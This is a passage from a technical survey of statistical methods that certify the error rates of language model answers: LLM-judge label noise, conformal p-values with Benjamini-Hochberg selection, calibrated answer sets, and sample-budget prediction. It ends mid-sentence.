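Even good model judges make errors often enough to matter when the error target is strict. In *ListQA* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items from model-generated lists. It was slightly stricter than the graders overall, but its disagreement rate of about 7% is still larger than a 5% error target.

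The effect on a certificate depends on which replies the judge gets wrong. In *SCOPE*, a selective judge that decides which of two replies people would prefer, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) flipped some of the calibration labels at random. They used the threshold rule from *LEC*, whose proof fails, but the experiment is still informative. With a 10% target and Qwen2.5-14B on the MT-Bench dataset, the results were:

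| Labels flipped | Coverage | True selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 47% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 0% | – |

This pattern arises because, if the true risk is $r$ and a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped, the measured risk is $r+\epsilon(1-2r)$. With 5% of labels flipped, a true risk of 5.3% is measured as 9.8%. With 10% flipped, even a perfect system appears wrong 10% of the time.

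Badshah and colleagues consider losing coverage the desirable way to fail. But this kind of failure depends on the noise being random. When most answers are right, random noise mislabels far more right answers as wrong than wrong answers as right. A judge that accepts half of all wrong answers and never rejects a right one halves the measured risk, so a certified risk of 10% would mean a true risk of 20%. Liu and colleagues' database experiments, described earlier, showed an excess of about this size.

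A judge's errors may also depend on the model's confidence. If a judge tends to accept fluent mistakes that the model also rates highly, its false matches are concentrated above the threshold, where they do the most damage. The risk is greater when the same model both generates and judges the answers, as Gemini Pro did on Temporal Sequences.

Ilia and Aziz measured how such errors affect comparisons between confidence scores. They collected human labels for replies by four small models and compared seven scores by how often a right reply outscored a wrong one. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the model's replies ranked last of the seven by human labels, at 67%. Labels from poor judges raised that figure by 29 percentage points on average and usually put entropy first. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best score was the model's stated confidence, at 92%. Even labels from good judges lowered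 it by 11 points on average. Each comparison rests on only about 100 replies, but the results suggest that a developer who uses an unchecked judge to pick a confidence score may pick the wrong one.

Lin and Dong require developers to choose the correctness rule before calibration and leave it unchanged. Otherwise, a developer could try several judges and keep whichever gives the lowest error rate.

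### Correcting for judge errors

If people and the judge both label a small sample, a developer can estimate how often the judge accepts right answers, $q_1$, and how often it rejects wrong ones, $q_0$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct a measured accuracy and to compute a confidence interval. In terms of the measured error rate $m$, the standard correction is

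$$r=\frac{m-(1-q_1)}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 10% and the judge rejects 80% of wrong answers. The true error rate is then 6.7% if the judge accepts 95% of right answers, and 11.4% if it accepts 99%.

Few confident answers are wrong, which makes $q_0$ hard to estimate. Among 200 human-labelled answers with a 10% error rate, only 20 are wrong. If the judge rejects 16 of those, the 95% interval for $q_0$ runs from 56% to 94%. With $q_1$ = 99%, the corrected error rate could be from 9.6% to 16%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes this uncertainty in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. In its experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, estimating the judge's rates gave the test much less statistical power than knowing them exactly.

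This correction also assumes that the two rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one model's rates for another, and the same concern applies to rates measured on all answers and then used for the most confident ones. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the correct threshold from noisy labels when the noise level is known, but it too assumes that, given the true label, labelling errors don't depend on the input.

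*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* requires no assumption about the pattern of errors. For a fixed threshold, its method measures the error rate with automatic labels on a large set, then adds the average difference between human and automatic labels on a small random sample. This is Lee and colleagues' equation with the first two terms combined into one correction, which needs only one bound.

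How much this helps depends on how often the judge and people disagree. When the large set is big enough to ignore its sampling error, the variance per human label is roughly the disagreement rate. With human labels alone, it is $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the error rate. If the disagreement rate is 7% and the error rate is 10%, the variance is 0.07 with the judge and 0.09 without it, so the automatic labels reduce the number of human labels needed by about a fifth. If the error rate is 5%, the variance without the judge falls to 0.048, and the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The judge may disagree with people less often on confident answers, which would make the correction more useful.

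For strict targets, a developer can instead use the judge to choose one threshold on a development set, then have people label a fresh sample of the answers above it. With δ = 5%, as few as 59 human labels can certify a 5% limit. The judge's mistakes can lead to a poor threshold, which may lower coverage or cause the test to fail, but they cannot invalidate the certificate.

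## Selecting reliable answers from a batch

The methods described so far fix a threshold before the new questions arrive. When many questions arrive together, a rule can also use the scores of the new answers to decide how many to release. Gui and colleagues' Conformal Alignment does this and keeps the batch false discovery rate at or below a target. It adapts a procedure that Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed for shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates.

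### From labelled answers to p-values

The developer starts with questions that have reference answers and uses a correctness rule to label each of the model's answers right or wrong. The developer then randomly splits these labeled examples into two parts and trains a small predictor, such as a logistic regression, on one of them. The predictor uses signals such as the agreement between repeated samples to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and this estimate is the confidence score. The other part, which is not used for training, is the calibration set.

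With $n$ calibration answers, the *conformal p-value* of a new answer $j$ is

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{wrong calibration answers that score at least as high as } j\}}{n+1}.$$

If two of 99 calibration answers are wrong and score at least as high as the new one, then $p$ = 3/100 = 0.03. The extra 1 in the numerator conservatively counts the new answer as wrong.

A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the answer has a 3% chance of being wrong. It limits a joint probability:

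$$\Pr(p_j\le t\ \text{ and answer } j \text{ is wrong})\le t.$$

This follows from the same pooling argument used for conformal risk control. If the new answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most 0.03, it must be one of the three highest-scoring wrong answers in the pool of 100, and the chance of that is at most 3 in 100.

An ordinary p-value would satisfy a stricter condition, that its chance of being at most $t$ is no more than $t$ *given* that the answer is wrong. Conformal p-values generally don't satisfy this condition. If 20 of the 100 pooled answers are wrong, a wrong answer has a 3 in 20 chance (15%) of being among the top three wrong answers. Jin and Candès also describe a version that meets the stricter condition by dividing by the number of wrong calibration answers plus one. With 19 wrong calibration answers, the p-value in the example would be 3/20 = 0.15 instead of 0.03, so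 this version selects fewer answers. The difference is largest for models that make few mistakes.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The next step uses the p-values to select answers, following a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in the batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and selects the answers with the $k$ smallest p-values.

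Suppose a batch has five answers, the calibration set has 99 and the target is 10%:

| Rank $k$ | Wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit $\alpha k/m$ | Estimated share wrong if the system releases $k$ answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 29 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30% |

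The third answer is the last in the ranking to fall within its limit, so the system releases the first three answers, including the second, which exceeds its own limit.

The last column shows the reasoning behind the limits. A p-value of 0.06 means that roughly 6 in 100 answers are wrong and score at least this high. A batch of five should therefore contain about 0.3 such answers, which is 10% of the three released. The procedure picks the lowest cutoff at which this estimated percentage is within the target.

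### Why the error rate stays within the target

The proof holds even though the procedure tries every cutoff in the batch without correcting for doing so, a kind of search that undermined some earlier proofs. The proof assigns each answer a value of $1/R$ if the answer is wrong and selected, where $R$ is the number of answers selected, and zero otherwise. These values add up to the share of selected answers that are wrong. With five answers and a 10% target, it is enough to show that the expected value for each answer is at most 2%.

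If $R$ were always 3, a selected answer would need a p-value of at most 0.06. The chance that an answer is wrong and has such a p-value is at most 6%, and the charge is one third, so the expected charge is at most 2%. Any other fixed value of $R$ gives the same bound. This calculation is harder in practice because $R$ varies and depends on the same calibration answers as the p-value.

Jin and Candès solve this by moving answer $j$ into the pool with the calibration answers and recomputing the other p-values from the pool. Suppose $j$ is wrong and selected. The p-values of lower-scoring answers stay the same, because $j$ takes the place of the extra 1. Higher-scoring answers get smaller p-values, but the procedure had already selected them. The selection therefore doesn't change, and its size depends only on the pool as a whole and the rest of the batch. Given the pool, $j$ is equally likely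 to be any of its members, so the 6% bound still holds.

The theorem requires $j$ to be exchangeable with the calibration answers given the rest of the batch, which is true of independent draws. It also assumes that no scores tie, which a developer can ensure by adding a little random noise. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and batches, so the share of wrong answers in a particular batch can exceed the target.

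### One question and very many

When a batch contains one answer, the procedure selects it if its p-value is at most $\alpha$. The false discovery rate is then the joint error rate, the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Bai and Jin show that in this case the procedure makes the same decision as conformal risk control.

An operator who treats every question as its own batch therefore limits only the joint error rate. The error rate among the selected cases can still be high, as Jin and Candès show. In a drug dataset where 3% of compounds were active, they selected every compound that a standard conformal method declared active with 90% confidence, meaning those with a p-value of at most 0.1. About 80% of the selected compounds were inactive. Even at 99% confidence, over 35% were inactive. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the error rate close to its target on the same data.

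As the batch and the calibration set both grow, the cutoff converges to a fixed value and the batch false discovery rate approaches the selective risk. Jin and Candès prove this assuming that some cutoffs have an estimated error rate clearly below the target.

If no cutoff is safe, the two rates can stay far apart. The model in the earlier example is wrong 40% of the time at every threshold. With a 20% target and a batch as large as the calibration set, the procedure selects at least one answer in about 28% of batches, whenever enough answers happen to outscore the wrong calibration answers. On average, 40% of the selected answers in those batches are wrong. The other batches count as zero, so the batch false discovery rate is about 11%, within the target.

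### Few labels and changing batches

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, for an answer that outscores every wrong calibration answer. To select $k$ answers, this value has to be within the limit $\alpha k/m$, so the procedure must select at least $m/(\alpha(n+1))$ answers or none. Gui and colleagues used batches of 500 questions and kept 30% of their labelled examples for calibration. At a 5% target, this gives:

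| Labelled examples | Calibration answers | Smallest p-value | Fewest answers the system can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.032 | 323 |
| 500 | 150 | 0.0066 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 0.0017 | 17 |

With 100 labelled examples, the system releases either at least 65% of the batch or nothing. In their main version, Jin and Candès multiply the extra 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. This can loosen the restriction by allowing smaller p-values, but it leaves some decisions partly to chance.

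Whether the system releases an answer also depends on the other answers in the batch. In the example with five answers, the fourth has a p-value of 0.09 and misses its limit of 0.08. If the batch had contained five more answers with p-values of 0.01, the same answer would have ranked ninth of ten, with a limit of 0.09, and the system would have released it. The target applies to the selected answers as a group, so adding safe answers can allow the release of a riskier one. A hospital could therefore release a report one day and withhold an identical report with the same score the next. In large batches drawn from the same population, the cutoff varies less, and only answers near it are affected.

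### Results on trivia questions and chest X-rays

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with two now outdated models, OPT-13B (2022) and LLaMA-2-13B-chat (2023). They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference was high enough. They used 20% of the labelled examples to tune the signals, 50% to train the predictor and 30% for calibration, and repeated the experiment 500 times for each setting.

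The average error rate stayed within the target throughout. At a 5% target, power (the share of right answers released) reached up to 0.50 for LLaMA. Because LLaMA was wrong on at most 25% of all questions, this means the system answered about 40% of them. OPT was wrong on about half of the questions, and its power at the same target was close to zero. Even with 2,000 labelled examples, the system can release OPT's answers only if at least 17 of them in the batch score higher than nearly all the wrong calibration answers.

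More labels improved power slightly, mainly at strict targets, and made the results less variable. The researchers concluded that a few hundred labelled examples were enough. They recommend using 30–50% of them to train the predictor, because much smaller or larger shares reduced power somewhat.

Using the models' raw self-evaluations as probabilities produced error rates above the target. Calibrating them brought the error rate within the target, but at strict targets the system then released almost none of OPT's answers.

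The labels were also imperfect. One question asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret*. The reference answer was "KitKat" and LLaMA answered "Kit Kat Klub", which the overlap rule marked as wrong. The predictor scored it 0.505, above that run's cutoff of 0.388, so the system released a correct answer that counted as an error.

For the chest X-ray experiments, the researchers trained a small model on 43,300 images to write radiology reports. They converted each report and the radiologist's own report into 14 yes-or-no findings, and counted the model's report as acceptable if at least 12 matched. The error rate again stayed within the target, but power was lower than on trivia questions. As before, 500 labelled examples were enough for useful results. In one case, the model wrongly described an enlarged heart. The predictor scored this report at 0.194, below the cutoff of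 0.592, so the system withheld it.

The acceptance rule is too lenient for clinical use. A report that misses a patient's only abnormality, such as a collapsed lung, can still match on 12 findings. A 5% error rate under this rule is a poor measure of how many reports contain a dangerous omission. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels can differ from human judgments and suggest using human evaluations instead.

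### Getting more answers from the same labels

Conformal Alignment uses each label either for training the predictor or for calibration. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses some labels for both. Its method mixes the calibration and batch answers and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal, it estimates the share of wrong answers among the remaining batch answers, and it stops when the estimate reaches the target. With a fixed ranking, it selects the same answers as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

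The ranking can now change as the method runs. Once the method has removed a calibration answer, its label can help retrain the predictor, which then reorders the remaining answers. People can also label removed batch answers for the predictor to learn from. The guarantee still holds because the analyst never learns which of the remaining answers belong to the batch and which are wrong calibration answers. Wrong answers from the two sources therefore stay exchangeable, and the number left in the calibration set can still be used to estimate the number left in the batch.

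In tests with LLaMA-2-13B-chat on conversational questions, the method had higher power than the original method at the same 10% target, and human labels for the declined answers raised power further. The gains were largest with only 100 labelled examples. The method also improved power on TriviaQA and chest X-rays. It suits a team whose experts already review declined answers, since their work also improves the predictor.

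*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies conformal selection to labels that a model writes for a dataset, including free-form ones. When the model was highly accurate, the method accepted nearly all its labels. It also had higher power than Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm on free-form tasks, partly because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average.

### Questions that arrive one at a time

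If the system reruns the procedure whenever a question arrives, it may have to withdraw an answer it has already given. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 10% target. The first answer has a p-value of 0.1, which is within the limit for a batch of one. The second has a p-value of 0.2. In a batch of two, the limits are 0.05 for the smaller p-value and 0.1 for the larger, so neither answer passes and the system would have to withdraw the first.

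Their method gives the question at position $t$ a fixed weight $\gamma_t$, with weights that add up to at most 1. If the system has selected $k$ answers so far, the limit for that question is $\alpha k\gamma_t$ instead of $\alpha k/m$. New questions can only increase $k$, so they never lower an earlier limit. The system can later release an answer it first declined, but it never withdraws a released answer. For independent questions, the false discovery rate is within the target at every point in the sequence.

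On TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the average error rate was within every target tested after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions. Longer sequences are harder because the weights have to shrink. In the default setting, the first weight is 0.01 and each later weight is 1% smaller than the last. By the 1,000th question, the p-value limit at a 10% target is about 0.00004, even if the system has selected every answer so far. Without random tie-breaking, a p-value that small requires more than 22,000 calibration answers, and the experiment used 400. A slower decay would let the system keep answering for longer but would lower power at the start.

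Feedback can help by providing new calibration data. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) updates the calibration set as true labels arrive. Its result that the p-values of wrong answers are independent requires each question's label to arrive before the next question. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (2026) extends sequential selection to data from several groups. When feedback is immediate, it considers each answer only once, on arrival. This is closer to how a chatbot works, since few users would wait for an answer that the system might release later, but chatbots rarely receive the correct answer immediately.

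### Other kinds of error and guarantee

Because some mistakes are worse than others, Bai and Jin extend the approach to losses $L$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of findings that a report gets wrong. They replace the p-value with an *e-value*, a non-negative number $E$ computed from the calibration data so that $\mathbb{E}[L\cdot E]\le 1$. For a single question, the system answers if $E\ge 1/\alpha$. Its loss is then at most $\alpha LE$, which averages at most $\alpha$. For a batch of $m$ questions, it selects the largest group of $k$ answers whose e-values are all at least $m/(\alpha k)$, which keeps the average loss per selected answer within the target.

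*Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer select answers that meet all of several requirements, or at least one of them. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) adapts Conformal Alignment to choose which inputs a small model should handle and which it should pass to a larger one.

An operator may also want to know how many answers could be wrong in the current batch, which cannot be determined from a limit on the average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides upper bounds on the actual share of wrong selections, and these bounds hold at all cutoffs simultaneously. The operator can therefore compare the bounds before choosing a cutoff without invalidating them.

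## Answer sets with a calibrated stopping rule

The systems described so far return one answer or none. A system can also return a set of answers, with a certificate that the set usually contains at least one acceptable answer. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Conformal Language Modeling*. It samples answers from a language model one at a time, and calibration determines when it stops and which answers it keeps.

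### Why conformal prediction needs a fixed list of labels

*Conformal prediction*, the method that conformal risk control generalises, also returns sets. Suppose each example has one true label out of 50. For each of 99 calibration examples, the developer computes a score that rises as the model's probability for the true label falls. To include the true label 90% of the time, the developer takes the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new example, the system scores all 50 labels and returns those that score at or below the cutoff. By the same pooling argument as for conformal risk control, this set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%.

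Free text has no list of labels to go through. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ different five-token strings, too many for any system to score. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, add that the same answer can be worded in many ways, so a set that had to contain the exact reference text would be far too large.

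Quach and colleagues therefore choose only among answers that the model has sampled, and they require only one of them to be acceptable under a correctness rule. Their guarantee is

$$\Pr\Big(\Pr\big(\text{the set contains an acceptable answer}\mid\text{calibration set}\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is the *set coverage*. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets produce a system whose answer set contains an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new questions. An answer set without an acceptable answer, including an empty one, is a *miss*.

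### Sampling with three thresholds

For each question, the system repeats these steps:

1. It samples an answer from the model.
2. It rejects the answer if its estimated quality is below the *quality threshold*.
3. It rejects the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set, according to the *similarity threshold*.
4. Otherwise it adds the answer to the set, and it stops if its confidence in the whole set has reached the *stopping threshold*.

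It also stops after a fixed number of samples, 20 in the experiments. Quality is the probability the model assigns to the answer, corrected for length, and similarity is ROUGE-L. In the following invented example, the question is what the capital of Australia is. The quality threshold is 0.05, the stopping threshold is 0.7, and the system's confidence in the set is the sum of the qualities of its answers.

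| Sample | Answer | Quality | Decision | Set confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney | 0.30 | Keep | 0.30 |
| 2 | Sydney | 0.30 | Reject as a duplicate | 0.30 |
| 3 | Austria | 0.02 | Reject for low quality | 0.30 |
| 4 | Canberra | 0.45 | Keep and stop | 0.75 |

The system returns "Sydney" and "Canberra", which counts as a success.

Quach and colleagues compared four ways of deciding when to stop:

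| Version | Confidence in the set | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| First-K | Number of samples | None |
| First-K with rejection | Number of samples, including rejected ones | Duplicates |
| Max | Quality of the best answer in the set | Duplicates and low quality |
| Sum | Total quality of the answers in the set | Duplicates and low quality |

With Max, the system samples until a single answer's quality reaches the stopping threshold. If the quality threshold for keeping an answer is at least as high as the stopping threshold, the first answer kept also ends the search, so the set never contains more than one answer.

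### How many samples a question needs

If every sample had the same known probability $p$ of being acceptable, independently of the others, no calibration would be necessary. All of $k$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the system needs

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln(1-p)}\right\rceil$$

samples. With $p$ = 0.3 and ε = 10%, the fraction is 6.46 and the answer is seven. Six samples would all fail 11.8% of the time, and seven fail 8.2% of the time.

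Real questions differ in difficulty, so the average success rate is misleading. Suppose a sample is acceptable with probability 50% on half of the questions and 10% on the other half. The average is still 30%, but seven samples now miss on 24% of questions, and the system needs 16 samples per question to get below 10%. If the system could use its confidence score to tell the two kinds of question apart, it could draw five samples for the easy ones and 17 for the hard ones. This would also keep the miss rate below 10%, but with an average of 11 samples per question instead of 16. The Max and Sum versions are designed to save samples in this way.

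### Calibrating the thresholds together

The three thresholds interact. Raising the quality threshold can remove the only acceptable answer from a set. But it can also slow the growth of the set's confidence, so that the system draws more samples and finds an acceptable answer it would otherwise have missed. Since the miss rate can move either way, conformal risk control doesn't apply. Quach and colleagues instead use the learn-then-test approach described earlier to test combinations of the three thresholds.

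The binomial test used for selective risk applies to each configuration, with misses counted instead of wrong answers. With 100 calibration questions, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a single configuration passes with up to four misses.

A grid with 100 values for each threshold contains a million configurations, so a union bound makes each test much stricter. With 500 calibration questions and the same ε and δ, a single test allows 38 misses, while a union bound over the grid allows 17. Quach and colleagues avoid most of this correction with *Pareto testing*. They use part of the calibration data to find the configurations that no other configuration beats on both miss rate and cost, and order these from most to least likely to meet the target. They then apply fixed-sequence testing in that order to the rest of the data.

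Unlike several proofs in earlier sections, this one holds, because the order of the tests doesn't depend on the data used for testing. The developer can then reuse the calibration data to pick the most efficient configuration that passed.

The cost function is half the average set size plus half the average share of *excess samples*, those drawn after the first acceptable answer. If the third sample is acceptable and the system draws five, the share is 40%. As printed, the formula counts set size in whole answers, while the share of excess samples is never above 1. Reducing the average set size by one answer therefore lowers the cost function at least as much as any possible reduction in the share of excess samples, so a developer who pays for each model call may want different weights.

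Calibration also takes many labels, because the developer has to know, for every calibration question, which of the 20 samples are acceptable. An automatic rule can label them easily, but 500 chest X-rays would require up to 10,000 judgments from radiologists. Kladny and colleagues need fewer judgments because they calibrate in stages. Their method first generates a set, then removes low-quality answers and near-duplicates in two separate steps. Set coverage is the product of three probabilities: that the first stage finds an acceptable answer, and that each of the two filters keeps at least one. If each probability is about 96.6%, set coverage is 90%. To calibrate the first stage, an expert only has to check samples until one is acceptable, which takes about three checks per question when $p$ = 0.3. However, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

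### Results on trivia, news summaries and chest X-rays

The trivia experiment used TriviaQA and LLaMA-13B, a now-obsolete model from 2023. The researchers gave the model 32 example questions with answers, and counted an answer as acceptable only if it matched a reference exactly, apart from case, articles and punctuation. In each of 100 trials, they randomly assigned about 1,470 questions to finding and ordering the configurations, 2,930 to testing them and 10,270 to measuring the results. They set δ to 5% and varied ε.

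The average miss rate never exceeded the target and was close to it for every version except First-K. The binomial test should produce this result, because with 2,930 questions and a 30% target, a configuration passes if its measured miss rate is at most about 28.6%. First-K can only adjust a whole number of samples, so its miss rate changes in steps and may end up well below the target. As with COIN, an average within the target doesn't show how often individual trials exceeded it.

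Averaged over the range of targets, Max and Sum returned sets less than half the size of First-K's. Adding rejection to First-K shrank its sets to a similar size, which suggests that most of the reduction came from removing duplicates, since a model often repeats a short trivia answer. The confidence function affected the number of samples more than the set size. Max drew far fewer excess samples than Sum and First-K, and First-K still sampled inefficiently with rejection. Max was therefore the best of the four for trivia.

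For news summaries, the researchers fine-tuned T5-XL, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and accepted a summary if its ROUGE-L overlap with a human-written one was at least 0.35. For chest X-rays, they trained a small model to write reports and accepted a report if all 14 findings extracted from it matched those in the radiologist's report. Gui and colleagues had required only 12 matches. The average miss rate again stayed within the target on both tasks. Max again drew the fewest excess samples. But First-K's sets were about as small as the others', probably because long texts are rarely similar enough to count as duplicates.

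The published examples show how much depends on the correctness rule. For one X-ray, the system stopped after three reports because the third brought its confidence above the threshold. The rule accepted the third report, which placed scarring in the right lung, although the radiologist had seen scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left. The 14 findings don't distinguish left from right. For a news story about boat debris from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, the rule rejected the first summary and accepted the nineteenth, although both report the same facts in slightly different words. By the printed scores and stopping threshold, the system should have stopped after the seventh sample. The X-ray examples also list an ε of 0.7, a very loose target that allows up to 70% of sets to contain no acceptable report, though one caption gives 30%.

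### A lenient rule gets many chances

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects that rules for acceptable answers may admit incomplete or misleading ones. The problem is worse for sets than for single answers, because a set counts as a success if the rule accepts any answer in it. Suppose a model judge accepts 2% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent. A set containing only wrong answers, 20 of them and all different, would then have a 33% chance of counting as a success during calibration.

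Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the rule used for calibration rejects some acceptable answers but never accepts an unacceptable one, although the sets become larger than necessary.

In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B translate spatial puzzles into logic programs, which a solver then ran. Their very lenient rule accepted any program the solver could parse, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether a program gives the right solution. Accuracy on one-step puzzles was 80%, compared with 45% for a baseline, but the baseline had only one sample per puzzle. On puzzles with 15 steps, well beyond the one to five steps in the calibration set, accuracy was 0.5%.

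Checking whether a program parses also requires no reference answer. A system can run this check on each new puzzle and keep sampling until a program passes, without any calibration. The same is true of code with a complete set of tests. Calibrated sets are useful when the system cannot check whether an answer is acceptable.

### Picking an answer from the set

A set with one right answer among five is useful only to someone who can recognise the right one. In the example with $p$ = 0.3, about 92% of sets of seven samples contain an acceptable answer, but a randomly chosen member is acceptable 30% of the time, the same as a single sample from the model. If sets can contain up to 20 answers, a set coverage of 90% guarantees only that a random pick is right at least 4.5% of the time.

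Picking the answer with the highest score is usually better than picking at random, but the guarantee doesn't apply to that answer either. In one of Quach and colleagues' examples, the system returned two summaries of an article on hormone therapy for prostate cancer. The acceptable summary scored 0.51 and the unacceptable one 0.91.

A developer who wants a certified single answer must first fix the rule for picking it, then label the answers the rule picks on a calibration set and apply one of the earlier tests for selective risk. The sampling procedure is then just a more compute-intensive way to generate an answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) has a similar title but certifies something closer to selective risk, a minimum success rate among responses whose score passes a threshold. Its proof assumes that the score is the exact probability of success.

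The guarantee is an average over sets of all sizes, so sets that contain only one answer may miss more often than the guaranteed rate. With 1,000 questions and a miss rate of 10%, there are 100 misses. If 400 questions get a single answer, all 100 misses could be among them, which would make 25% of the single answers wrong.

Quach and colleagues partly address this with a second calibrated rule, which highlights individual sentences that are probably correct. For a chosen α, every highlighted sentence is correct for at least a fraction 1 − α of inputs. As before, this holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. An input with no highlighted sentences counts as correct. In the X-ray example with the misplaced scarring, the system highlighted routine statements, such as the normal outline of the heart, and left the scarring out. But α was 70% in that example, so up to 70% of inputs could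 have a wrong sentence highlighted.

### When a set beats an abstention

A set is more useful than an abstention if a person can check candidates faster than they could produce an answer. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to write a report and 30 seconds to check a draft. The radiologist reads every draft in the set and writes a new report if none is acceptable. If 90% of sets contain an acceptable draft, the sets save time as long as they average fewer than nine drafts. Abstention is better when the user cannot judge the candidates, such as when a patient asks a chatbot about a drug dose and would receive five conflicting doses. It is also better when another program will act on the output without checking it.

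A system can always meet a joint error target by abstaining, but it can't meet a set coverage target that way, because an empty set counts as a miss. The miss rate is lowest when the system keeps all 20 samples for every question. It can't go lower because, as Azizi (2026) points out in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, no threshold can add a reference answer that the model never sampled.

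If no configuration passes the test, the procedure returns no thresholds, and the system has to decline the whole task, including the easy questions. The calibration set may be too small to certify a target that is achievable. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, no configuration can pass with fewer than 29 calibration questions, even if it has no misses. The developer can collect more labels, use a better model, allow more samples or accept a higher ε. Someone who tries several values of ε on the same data should divide δ among them.

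## Answer sets when sampling can fail

The calibrated stopping rule from Quach and colleagues either finds thresholds that meet the target or declines the whole task. Sometimes it has to decline, because there are questions on which the model never produces an acceptable answer, however often it is sampled. Suppose that on 700 of 1,000 questions each sample is acceptable with probability 50%, on 200 with probability 10%, and on the last 100 never. If the samples are independent, the expected numbers of questions without an acceptable answer are:

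| Samples per question | Misses among the 700 | Among the 200 | Among the 100 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 118 | 100 | 24.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 70 | 100 | 17.0% |
| 25 | 0 | 14 | 100 | 11.4% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |

A limit of 25 samples therefore sets a floor of 11.4% on the miss rate, and no limit brings it below 10%.

Real models show the same pattern. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on conversational questions from CoQA. The model had no acceptable answer for 37.2% of questions after one sample and about 22.3% after 19, by which point further samples barely helped. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved about 85% of competition problems from the MATH dataset within 25 samples, which leaves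 a floor of about 15%.

The floor also depends on how varied the samples are. On trivia questions, Shahrokhi and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answer. About 23 samples from GPT-4o-mini contained only 1.6 different answers on average, so most of the samples added no new answer.

If the target is below the floor, the system has to decline some questions, but it need not decline all of them. In the example, declining 15 of the 100 hopeless questions would bring the miss rate below 10%, but it is difficult to recognise which questions are hopeless.

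### Predicting the number of samples from the question

Shahrokhi and colleagues predict from the question alone how many samples it needs, and abstain if the number exceeds the budget. Their method, called *generative prediction sets* (GPS), works as follows with a budget of 25 samples and an allowed miss rate of ε:

1. On a separate set of training questions, the developer trains a small predictor to estimate the probability $\hat f(x)$ that a single sample is acceptable. The better version uses a language model's internal activations as it reads the question. GPT-4o-mini's activations are not public, so the researchers used those of Phi-2, a small open model.
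2. The formula from the previous section turns this probability into a first guess, $\hat q(x)=\lceil\ln\varepsilon/\ln(1-\hat f(x))\rceil$.
3. For each calibration question, the developer counts the samples up to the first acceptable one. This number is $K$, and it is set to 26 if all 25 samples fail. The shortfall is $\max(0, K-\hat q(x))$.
4. The developer sorts the $n$ shortfalls and takes the one at position $\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil$ as a correction $Q$.
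5. For a new question, the system draws $\hat q(x)+Q$ samples and returns the distinct answers. If that number is above 25, it abstains without sampling.

With 99 calibration questions and ε = 10%, $Q$ is the 90th smallest shortfall. Suppose $Q$ is 4. If a question's estimated success probability is 30%, the first guess is 7 samples, so the question gets 7 + 4 = 11. If the estimated probability is 10%, the first guess is 22, so the total would be 26 and the system abstains.

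By the usual pooling argument, $K\le\hat q(x)+Q$ for a new question with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system answers, this inequality means that the set contains an acceptable answer. If it abstains, the inequality always holds, because $K$ is never above 26. The exact guarantee is therefore

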